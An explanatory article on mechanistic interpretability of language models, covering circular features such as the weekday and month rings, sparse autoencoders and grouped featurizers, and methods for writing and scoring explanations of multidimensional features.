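# How to explain and score circular and multidimensional features in neural networks

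## Circular features and how explanations of features are scored

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents in its internal activity, such as a passage being in Arabic script or a word naming a day of the week. Most research on language models has treated each feature as a single direction in the network's internal space, but some features appear to need more than one dimension. A multidimensional feature occupies a plane or a larger subspace, and a circular feature is a multidimensional feature whose values lie around a ring. The standard example is the days of the week, where Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday on the ring.

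Researchers usually explain a feature in words and then test the explanation automatically. One language model writes a short description of the feature, and a model that sees only this description predicts when the feature will be active. This method was developed for single neurons and single directions, and its scores only partly apply to circular features.

### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

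A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the entries, and a single number measures how far an activation vector extends along it.

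The idea that a concept is such a direction goes back to older work on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims within this idea. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the network combines two features by adding their vectors and represents a more intense feature with a longer vector. Olah regards the second claim as deeper, and a ring can satisfy it. Each point on the ring defines a ray from the origin. Moving outward along the ray makes the feature stronger, while changing the angle changes the meaning, say from Tuesday to Wednesday.

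Finding the directions is hard because individual neurons seldom correspond to one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few features are active at a time.

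A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo the superposition. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of values $f_1(x), f_2(x), \ldots$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset and each $d_i$ is a learned direction. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the values $f_i$. The penalty keeps most of these values at zero. Each unit of the autoencoder is called a latent and has one direction, $d_i$, and one activation value per token, $f_i(x)$. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to two small Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders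 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Papers in this field often call the latents "features" as well, which can be confusing when a single feature is spread over several latents.

### When a feature needs more than one dimension

One can call any pair of numbers a two-dimensional feature, so a useful definition has to exclude pairs that are really two separate features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, proposes such a definition.

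Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector of $d$ numbers to every input in some subset of all inputs, on which the feature is called active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of these vectors lets the coordinates be split into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are either independent or form a mixture. The parts are independent if $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Latitude and longitude might be independent across the places mentioned in a body of text. The parts form a mixture if their joint distribution combines two pieces that never overlap, one of them lower-dimensional, so that on some share of the inputs $b$ is zero and only $a$ varies. A feature for dog breeds with a separate axis for each breed would be a mixture, because no two axes are ever nonzero together. If no rotation and shift allows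 either kind of split, the feature is irreducible, and they count only irreducible features as truly multidimensional.

A full circle is a clear example of an irreducible feature. Knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to two values, so the two are far from independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this because it looks the same from every angle. No straight line contains more than a tiny part of the circle, either. The seven days of the week are a less clear example. If each day were one exact point and all seven were equally common, a line through two corners of the heptagon would contain two-sevenths of the active inputs, and the feature would be a mixture under a strict reading of the definition.

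Real activations scatter and rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the conditions with two measurements. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that any thin band around a straight line can capture. For the weekdays, the band extended a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Points between the named days would lower the mixture index further, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) leaves open whether the ring has such points.

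### The weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for irreducible features. An autoencoder with only two latents for a ring would have to activate both on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so it is likely to learn many latents with neighbouring directions that together tile the curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) measures the extent of this tiling by counting the latents active along the curve. To find such groups of latents, Engels and colleagues clustered latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time, and inspected the resulting point clouds.

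In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues found three circles, for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, they found circles for the days and the months. The GPT-2 clusters ranked near the top on a combination of the two indices, at 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Engels and colleagues could not determine why so few other clusters made sense. They may have failed to recognise what some high-scoring clusters represent, or there may not be many such features to find.

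The weekday ring, which includes Saturday and Sunday, resembles a cone. Its circle usually appears in the cluster's second and third principal components, the axes with the second and third most variation. The first component tracks intensity, which shows up as the circle's radius. An input therefore has two separate properties with respect to the ring. Presence is how strongly the feature is active, which for a group of latents is the length of their combined activation vector. Position is where the input falls on the ring.

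A model might never use a circle that appears in a plot. To test this, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts that require calendar arithmetic. The weekday prompts have the form "Two days from Monday is", and combining seven starting days with durations of one to seven days gives 49 of them. Combining twelve months with twelve durations gives 144 month prompts. Mistral 7B completed 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, completed 29 and 143, and its activations on the day or month word also formed circles. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would yield, so having the circles is evidently not enough to do the arithmetic.

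Engels and colleagues then intervened directly on the ring in the two larger models. They fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components of the activations to a circle on which day number $\alpha$ sits at the angle $2\pi\alpha/7$. While the model processed a prompt about one day, they moved the activation's point on this circle to the position of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. They tested six alternatives for each weekday prompt and eleven for each month prompt, for totals of 294 and 1,584 trials. In the early layers, moving the point changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they swept the point over a grid of radii and angles in Mistral 7B, the results indicated that the angle encodes the day.

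The circle found by clustering the autoencoder's latents was nearly as effective as the fitted circle at switching the model's answer. The switch was measured as the model's raw score for the old answer minus its raw score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger switch. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average was −2.58 with the fitted circle and −2.01 with the one from clustering. This is good evidence that the clustered latents capture something the model relies on.

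It is weaker evidence about how the model does the sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model Engels and colleagues tested, represents the starting day or month on a circle, adds with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary numbers, and converts the sum back to circular form in its late layers. Small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, by contrast, do something like adding by turning around the circle. Engels and colleagues had described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. That is too strong, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, where the circle looks more like the format in which the model holds the day or month before and after the calculation.

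### Explain, simulate, compare

An autoencoder can have millions of latents, far more than people can inspect. The usual way to label them comes from an automated procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues devised at OpenAI for neurons in GPT-2, described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Cunningham and colleagues later applied it to latents.

They took a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of a collection of web text and recorded the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They gave GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, along with the rescaled values, and asked it to suggest an explanation of what makes the latent active. GPT-3.5 then received the explanation and ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random, and predicted an activation for each token.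 A model in this role is called a simulator, and it must make its predictions without seeing any of the true activations for that text. Finally, they compared the 640 predictions with the measured values.

The comparison is a Pearson correlation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the form in OpenAI's released code, which pools the tokens of all fragments:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

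Here $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the simulated one, and bars denote averages. A score of 1 means the two have a perfect linear relation with positive slope, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction or adding 3 to each doesn't change the score, so the simulator only has to match the true activations up to a positive scale factor and a constant shift.

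Scores were often modest. Cunningham and colleagues report one latent whose explanation, about the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, which GPT-4 took to respond to legal terms and court cases, scored 0.19, and a third, explained as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11. Scores for neurons were poorer still. OpenAI's announcement reported that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations scoring 0.8 or more.

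Most latents are inactive on most text, so a small random sample of fragments may contain no strong activations. The procedure therefore adds fragments from the top of the activation range. Bricken and colleagues point out that, for a sparse latent, this mixture mainly tests whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero. In their own version, they drew half of the examples from across the whole range of activation strengths. They used 60 examples of nine tokens each and a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values.

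### From graded predictions to yes or no

If the test mostly measures whether an explanation can tell active contexts from inactive ones, we might as well test that directly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) takes roughly this position, arguing that an explanation should serve as a binary classifier that separates the contexts where a latent is active from those where it is not. The argument is based on sparsity. Activating contexts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for any one latent, so a predictor with only two outputs, zero and the latent's average value when active, could capture most of the variance.

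Their pipeline begins much as before, with an explainer model that reads 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each and writes an explanation. Two of the several scoring methods have become common. In detection, a scorer model reads the explanation and a whole passage and predicts whether the latent is active in it. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are correct. Both methods can run at scale because the scorer gives one short answer per passage, which takes less compute than the older simulator's number for every token.

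Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adopted detection for a benchmark that they ran on more than 200 autoencoders. A model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict which held-out passages activate the latent. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use the same score and define it as the fraction of passages that the model correctly labels as active or inactive. How strongly the latent was active in a passage does not affect the score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the same test among SAEBench's current metrics.

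Researchers still use graded simulation. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists eleven studies under simulator correlation and only Paulo and colleagues under detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores agree best with simulation scores. They think this is because simulating a sparse latent mostly means picking the tokens where it is not zero.

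Both kinds of score can be unreliable even for an ordinary latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with key components frozen at random values scored about as well as fully trained ones, so a high score does not establish that training found real structure in the model. Chen found a flaw in stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents, where the activating passages were nearly always cropped so that the strongest token sat in the middle. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on active and inactive passages, so guessing earns 0.5.) Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880 if the marks on inactive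 passages are placed at random. Better test passages can fix this problem. On natural text cut at random points, one simulator scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

An explanation of a ring can score well without describing the order of the items or where any of them lies, and better passages would not fix this. Suppose the weekday ring is scored as a single unit, with the length of its activation vector as its activation. Given sentences about Monday deliveries and Friday exams, the explainer produces "names of weekdays". A yes-or-no scorer then answers yes for every held-out passage with a day name in it and no for the rest. If the ring is active on exactly those passages, the accuracy is 1. A graded simulator that predicts 10 on each day name and 0 everywhere else gets a correlation close to 1, provided that the ring is about equally active for each day.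 But a reader who has the explanation and learns that the feature is active on a hidden word still can't tell which of the seven days it is. The score doesn't reflect this, because passages about Tuesday and Saturday get the same prediction and both count as correct.

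## Choosing what to explain: one latent, a group or a subspace

In the weekday example, the score is for the whole ring, but a researcher could also have scored its latents one at a time. Suppose one latent is active only on the word "Tuesday". The explanation "the word Tuesday" then has an accuracy of 1, just as "names of weekdays" does for the ring. Six more latents could have equally accurate explanations for the other days. Someone who read all seven explanations would know which day each latent responds to, but not that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday on the ring. A score therefore means little unless we know whether it is for a single latent, a group of latents or a subspace that the autoencoder learned as one piece.

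### How latents cover a curve

Researchers call the curve or surface on which a feature's values lie a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent one. In compact capture, a small fixed set $S$ of latents reconstructs every point $x$ on the manifold to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

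$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

Three directions 120 degrees apart would be enough to reach every point on a ring centred on the origin of a plane. Two perpendicular directions would reach only a quarter of it, because activations can't be negative. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. In shattering, almost entirely separate sets of latents cover different stretches of the curve, such as one latent per weekday. In dilution, the stretches overlap and several latents are active at each point, but no small set accounts for the whole curve.

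Bhalla and colleagues produced all three outcomes on synthetic data by varying how many latents could be active at once. They embedded 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and trained autoencoders on sparse sums of them. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents, shattered them with fewer and diluted them with more.

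Five types of autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B ended up diluted. The reconstruction of each manifold kept improving as latents were added, well past the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. Among the latents for years, some were active once every ten years, tracking the last digit, while others encoded the decade. Among those for weekdays, different latents were selective for different days.

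Each of these latents can have its own accurate explanation. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its study, gives an example from a temperature manifold. A latent at one end is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and a latent at the other end has a label about extreme heat. Both labels could score well without describing the temperature scale that connects the two latents.

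### Why autoencoders tile

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives a geometric reason for tiling. If only one latent can be active per point, every reconstructed point lies along a single latent's direction, so each latent reconstructs a ring accurately only over a short arc. If the permitted error is a tenth of the ring's radius, the arc spans about 11.5 degrees, and covering the ring takes 32 latents. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles that number.

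Their theorem generalises this to a feature that occupies $d$ dimensions when at most $k$ latents, with $k$ smaller than $d$, can be active for it at once. The number of directions $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge C \left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the error. For a three-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error quadruples the bound. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the problem disappears, because $d$ directions can reconstruct every point exactly if their coefficients may be negative. The theorem also assumes that the feature's values fill a continuous patch. If the weekday ring were only seven exact points, seven latents would cover it perfectly and the bound would not apply.

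The limit on $k$ may not matter much in practice, because most autoencoders can activate dozens of latents on a token, but the sparsity penalty has a similar effect. If a point lies halfway between two perpendicular directions at distance $t$ from the origin, reconstructing it from those directions takes two activations that add up to about $1.41t$. A third direction pointing straight at it needs an activation of only $t$. Because the penalty grows with the sum of the activations, adding the third direction lowers the training loss even though the first two already span the plane. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this for features spread evenly over a sphere. The proof does not cover autoencoders that cap the number of active latents instead of penalising their total activation.

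The more latents an autoencoder uses to tile a common curve, the fewer it has for rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as allocating $N$ latents among features. In this model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a curved feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, an extra latent often lowers the loss more by tiling a common curve more finely than by representing a new feature. The number of distinct features found then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was curved, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

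Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave like this, since nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Their autoencoders tiled a perfect circle with dozens of latents, but didn't tile synthetic shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre. The weekday ring's radius varies with intensity, so an autoencoder may use fewer latents on it than on a perfect circle. The Llama results show that some tiling occurs in practice, but they don't show that it uses up most of the latents.

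Dalili and Mahdavi use the months in layer 8 of Mistral 7B to illustrate how results can change when the unit is a group instead of a single latent. They selected 77 latents from an ordinary autoencoder and 8 groups from one they designed, all of which respond to month names. The 12 latents that dominate the month ring carried 28% of the selected latents' activity on month names, while two groups carried 67% of the selected groups' activity. The monthly averages within the leading group form a complete ring in calendar order.

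The ring is better evidence than the percentages, which come from an unequal comparison. The two groups are a quarter of their set of eight, while the 12 latents are less than a sixth of their set of 77. The two groups also contain 16 directions in total, compared with 12 for the latents. The ordinary autoencoder, which Engels and colleagues had published, had twice as many directions and twice as much training data as the other one.

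### Grouping latents after training

One way to get a group is to cluster the latents of an ordinary autoencoder. In the simplest version of their method, Engels and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold, and treated each connected set as a cluster. The latents for Monday and Thursday can therefore end up in the same cluster through a chain of latents between them, even if the two point in quite different directions. The cluster's combined activation vector then gives presence and position, as it did for the weekday ring.

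Clusters found by similarity tend to contain more latents than dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi counted the dimensions needed to account for 80% of the variation among the latents' directions in each cluster. Among clusters of more than three latents, they found a median of 2.18 latents per dimension in a published GPT-2 autoencoder and 1.67 in the one for Mistral 7B.

Most clusters are not rings, and inspecting a thousand plots by eye is slow. The separability and mixture indices of Engels and colleagues make it possible to screen the clusters automatically. For a cloud of reconstructed points $f$, the indices are

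$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,c} \Pr\!\left( |v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]} \right)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the two parts, $a$ and $b$, of the rotated coordinates, and $v$, $c$ and $\epsilon$ set the orientation, offset and relative width of the thin band.

Engels and colleagues computed both indices only in two dimensions. They projected each cluster onto the planes of its principal components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. In each plane, they estimated the mutual information at a series of rotation angles and used gradient descent to search for the band containing the most points. They averaged each index over the planes and ranked the clusters by $S(1-M_\epsilon)$.

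This is a rough filter. Ranking the clusters on each index separately and then combining the two positions dropped the month cluster from 28th to 105th, while the weekday and year clusters stayed near the top. The filter could also miss a feature that needs three dimensions, since no single plane shows all of it.

Latents can also belong together without pointing in similar directions. Those that compactly capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular, and those that tile distant parts of it have no reason to be similar. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which latents are active together. Raw counts are misleading, because a latent that is active almost everywhere coincides with everything. They fitted an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not:

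$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big( \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i \Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct tie between two latents after controlling for the others. A positive tie means the latents tend to be active together, as in compact capture. A strongly negative tie means one tends to be inactive when the other is active, as when two latents cover different weekdays. Both are evidence of a shared manifold, so the method groups latents with strong ties of either sign.

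The team compared five measures of relatedness on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of joint activity separated the three sets most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths failed. This seems to contradict Engels and colleagues, who used cosine similarity successfully, but nine latents are a small test. The top three weekday latents may be far apart on the ring and so dissimilar, while a full autoencoder contains latents between them that link them through similar neighbours.

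On a larger scale, the Ising method recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias in Llama-3.1-8B, and an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard grouping latents after training as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes it harder to see which ones are active together.

### Learning groups directly

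The alternative is to build the groups into the autoencoder, so that several directions switch on and off as one unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this with block-sparse featurizers, which they developed for vision models. Each group $g$, or block, has a matrix $D_g$ of $b$ directions and a list $z_g$ of $b$ values. Ideally, the featurizer would choose the values that minimise

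$$\tfrac{1}{2} \Big\| x - \sum_g z_g D_g \Big\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of groups with } z_g \neq 0)$$

The penalty for an active group is fixed, whatever the values inside it, so the training objective no longer favors adding a direction for every stretch of a curve. Minimizing this objective exactly is impractical, so Fel and colleagues tested three approximations. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the groups with the longest value vectors. The Grassmannian version selects groups in the same way but uses one set of directions, perpendicular within each group, for both encoding and decoding. The group-lasso version shortens every group's vector by a fixed amount and drops the groups that reach zero.

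Presence is the length of $z_g$, and position is the location of the group's contribution $z_g D_g$ within its subspace. The individual values in $z_g$ have no fixed meaning. For any rotation matrix $Q$,

$$z_g D_g = (z_g Q^\top)(Q D_g)$$

so we can rotate the directions, rotate the values to match, and get the same contribution and the same presence. An explanation such as "the first value is high near the weekend" could be true of one trained featurizer and false of an equally good one.

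Fel and colleagues deal with this by describing positions along the principal components of each group's contributions. This convention is usable when a feature varies more in some directions than in others. It does not help much with an evenly filled ring, which varies equally in every direction of its plane, so small irregularities in the data determine where the axes fall. Any comparison of predicted and measured positions has to allow for an arbitrary rotation.

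Dalili and Mahdavi apply much the same idea to language models with subspace-aware sparse autoencoders. For GPT-2, they trained 4,096 groups of six directions each, with 20 groups active on every token. Again, the length of a group's value vector gives its presence and the vector itself gives the position. An added penalty discourages a group from using more dimensions than its feature needs. On synthetic data, the penalty reduced the average effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above the one dimension needed. They acknowledge that learning a subspace doesn't provide meaningful coordinates inside it, and that they often had to interpret groups by hand.

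The width of the groups also affects how much of a concept family, such as weekdays or colours, other units carry when the family's main units fall short. Dalili and Mahdavi found that narrowing the groups from six directions to two raised this share from 23.9% to 43.4%.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use an older statistical model, the mixture of factor analyzers, on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It divides the activation space into as many as 32,000 overlapping regions. Region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and a matrix $W_k$ of ten directions, and the model describes an activation there as

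$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \text{noise}$$

The counterpart of presence is the region's responsibility, the probability that $x$ came from region $k$ and not from another:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(x \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(x \mid j)}$$

$\pi_k$ is the overall share of activations that the model assigns to the region. Responsibility measures how well the region fits an activation, but not how intense a feature is, so it covers only part of what presence means for the other methods. Position is the estimated $z_k$, the offset from the region's centre. The axes are arbitrary here too, because rotating the columns of $W_k$ leaves the region's shape unchanged. Shafran and colleagues also found that a concept often spans several neighbouring regions, as emotions do, so a researcher may still have to group the regions.

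Fel and colleagues also tested SMixAE, a featurizer with multidimensional units that Francel introduced in 2026. They read its units like their own blocks, treating the length of a unit's contribution as presence and its location as position. SMixAE sets negative values to zero, which confines each unit to a cone, so the unit can't cover all of a centred ring. This also restricts rotation, because rotating non-negative values usually makes some of them negative. But an axis fixed for this reason need not correspond to anything meaningful.

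### Recovering known shapes

With synthetic data, researchers know which features are present and where each one lies, so they can check directly whether a unit has recovered a feature. Fel and colleagues added together a few known shapes at a time and matched each shape to the unit whose activity best predicted its presence. They then calculated $R^2$, the share of variation in the shape's true contribution that the matched unit reconstructs. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a harder test of this kind with 128 features, half straight lines and half curved. These features need at least 192 dimensions in total but share a 128-dimensional space, so their subspaces must overlap.

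| Unit | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram, independent features | Jerpelea and Ananthram, correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single latent | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped after training (two methods) | not tested | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Block-sparse group | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SMixAE unit | 0.71 | not tested | not tested |
| Factor-analyzer region | 0.38 | not tested | not tested |

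In the test by Fel and colleagues, the groups came close to the best possible score, which was about 0.99. The comparison with single latents favors the groups, though, because one latent has only one direction and cannot reconstruct a ring, even when the autoencoder's latents together cover it well. In the harder test, grouping the latents after training closed about 70% of the gap between single latents and block-sparse groups when features occurred independently. When features tended to occur together, the block-sparse score didn't change, but grouping after training did less well, because the grouping methods rely on joint activity and can mistake two associated features for one.

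Factor analyzers score low because they treat each activation as coming from one region, whereas each synthetic activation is a sum of several features. They reconstruct it as a weighted average over regions, which cannot reproduce the sum. When Fel and colleagues added the regions' contributions instead, recovery rose to 0.88. Allowing negative values in SMixAE and selecting whole groups by length raised its score to 0.85.

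Learned groups have a version of the tiling problem, in which one feature is split across several groups. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block-sparse featurizers that differed only in their random starting values, and counted how many groups each feature needed to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8. Some features needed one group, some needed two, and others didn't reach it even with eight. But every feature fitted into a single group in at least one of the ten runs. Changing the number of groups didn't prevent the splitting, and allowing more active groups made it worse.

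The two halves of a split feature usually occupy nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace, instead of covering different stretches of the curve. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two groups in each pair began to specialise in the feature at about the same time and grew more alike for a while, then moved apart. The researchers say they don't fully understand why.

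For the weekday ring, such a split could put the horizontal coordinate in one group and the vertical coordinate in another. Two days at the same height would then have the same position in the second group, so no explanation of that group alone could distinguish them.

Jerpelea and Ananthram propose a selection rule that reduces splitting. When two overlapping groups compete to represent an input, only the one with the longer vector stays active. If their overlap later grows large enough, the group that has won more often keeps the feature permanently. On the correlated data, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. They also trained block-sparse featurizers on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, and found that most of the features they examined were split among several groups.

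### Checks before explaining a group

Before writing an explanation, we should measure how much of the feature the group captures. For the weekday ring, we can collect activations for all seven days in varied sentences, reconstruct them from the candidate group, and then add the next most relevant group. If the reconstruction improves a lot, the feature is probably split, and we should explain and score the two groups as one unit. We can also train again from a different random start to see whether the same groups appear. When Jerpelea and Ananthram matched groups between two runs by their activity, most had a clear counterpart, and the matches were weakest for features that tend to split.

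The opposite problem is a group that combines too many concepts. Group 1473 in the GPT-2 autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different parts of its subspace, but its five most strongly activating passages all contain a weekday. An explainer given only those passages would probably write "names of weekdays" and omit the months, years and seasons. Examples should therefore come from the whole range of activation strengths and from different parts of the subspace. Jerpelea and Ananthram also found up to three unrelated straight-line features sharing one three-dimensional group.

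Published plots can make groups look tidier than they usually are. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) reports that selecting the manifolds in its main figure took about an hour. It also shows the first four units, unselected, and one of these responds to words like "global" on one side and words like "believe" on the other. The separability and mixture indices give a less subjective check, preferably when computed in several planes and compared with ordinary clusters.

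The way a plot is made can also produce a ring. For one plot of Group 1473, Dalili and Mahdavi fitted a linear map that moved the monthly averages towards evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. Such a plot is weak evidence that the averages formed a ring before the fit. Computing principal components without calendar labels would be a stronger test, as would fitting the map on some months and testing it on the others.

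Finally, we can check whether the model uses the group. Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral 7B sentences that call for a repeated month name and removed the part of the activation that lay in the month group's subspace. The total probability of month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. For weekdays, the probability fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. The group matters, although the remaining probability suggests that the model also stores the information elsewhere. Because the measure adds up the probabilities of all the months, it can't show whether the activation's position on the ring determines which month the model names. Testing that requires moving the activation around the ring, as Engels and colleagues did, and checking whether the model names a different month.

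## Writing an explanation that says where on the curve an input falls

A group that passes these checks still needs a description. The label "names of weekdays" describes when the feature is active but not where on the ring an input falls. A parameterized explanation also describes which quantity the feature tracks and how values of that quantity map to positions. Given this explanation, a simulator should be able to predict where on the ring the activation will fall for a new sentence about Wednesday.

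### The parts of the explanation

The rule for position has two steps, which we can write as

$$p(x) = g(q(x))$$

Here $q$ extracts a quantity from the input $x$, and $g$ maps that quantity to a point in the group's subspace. If we number the days from Monday = 0, the sentence "The parcel arrives on Wednesday" gives $q = 2$. For an evenly spaced ring,

$$g(q) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi q}{P},\ \sin\frac{2\pi q}{P}\right)$$

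where $P$ is the number of steps in a full turn. With $P = 7$, each day lies about 51 degrees from the next. The starting angle and the direction of travel are only conventions, since the group's axes are arbitrary. Before comparing predicted and measured positions, we remove such differences by alignment, which means finding the rotation, reflection, shift and scaling that best match the two sets.

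The explanation must also specify whether the scale wraps around. If it does, $g(q + P) = g(q)$, and the day after Sunday is back at Monday's point. A round-looking plot isn't enough to tell whether the scale wraps. Engels and colleagues reported a circle for the years of the twentieth century, but Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, describe the same years as forming a U. On a closed circle, 1999 would lie next to 1900, but on a U the two years would be at opposite ends.

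The formula gives a point for every number, including $q = 1.5$, so a list of the observed values shows which points the examples support. The last part of the explanation lists changes to the input that should leave the position unchanged, such as writing "Tue." for "Tuesday" or changing the subject of the sentence. This makes the explanation easier to refute, since a single context in which "Tue." reliably lands near Friday would refute it.

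Researchers should also record the layer and token where they read the activation. Tiblias and colleagues gave models short texts about three people and varied only the final question, and the shape they found for the same dates changed with the question. Some features need more than one quantity. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere, so an explanation of that feature would need two angles, one that wraps around and one that runs from pole to pole.

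The following explanations of the weekday and month rings are constructed illustrations. The ordinary label for the first is "names of weekdays". A parameterized explanation might read:

> The feature is active on words that name a day of the week. The seven days lie around a ring in calendar order, about 51 degrees apart, with Sunday next to Monday. The examples include all seven English names but no times of day. Abbreviations, capital letters and the subject of the sentence should not change a day's position on the ring.

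For the months, the ordinary label is "months of the year", and the longer version might be:

> The feature is active on words that name a month, including "May" and "March" when they are months rather than verbs. Position on a ring tracks the month's number from 1 to 12, with neighboring months about 30 degrees apart and December next to January. The examples include all twelve English names but no dates within a month. The year, the event and the spelling ("Sept." or "September") should not change the position.

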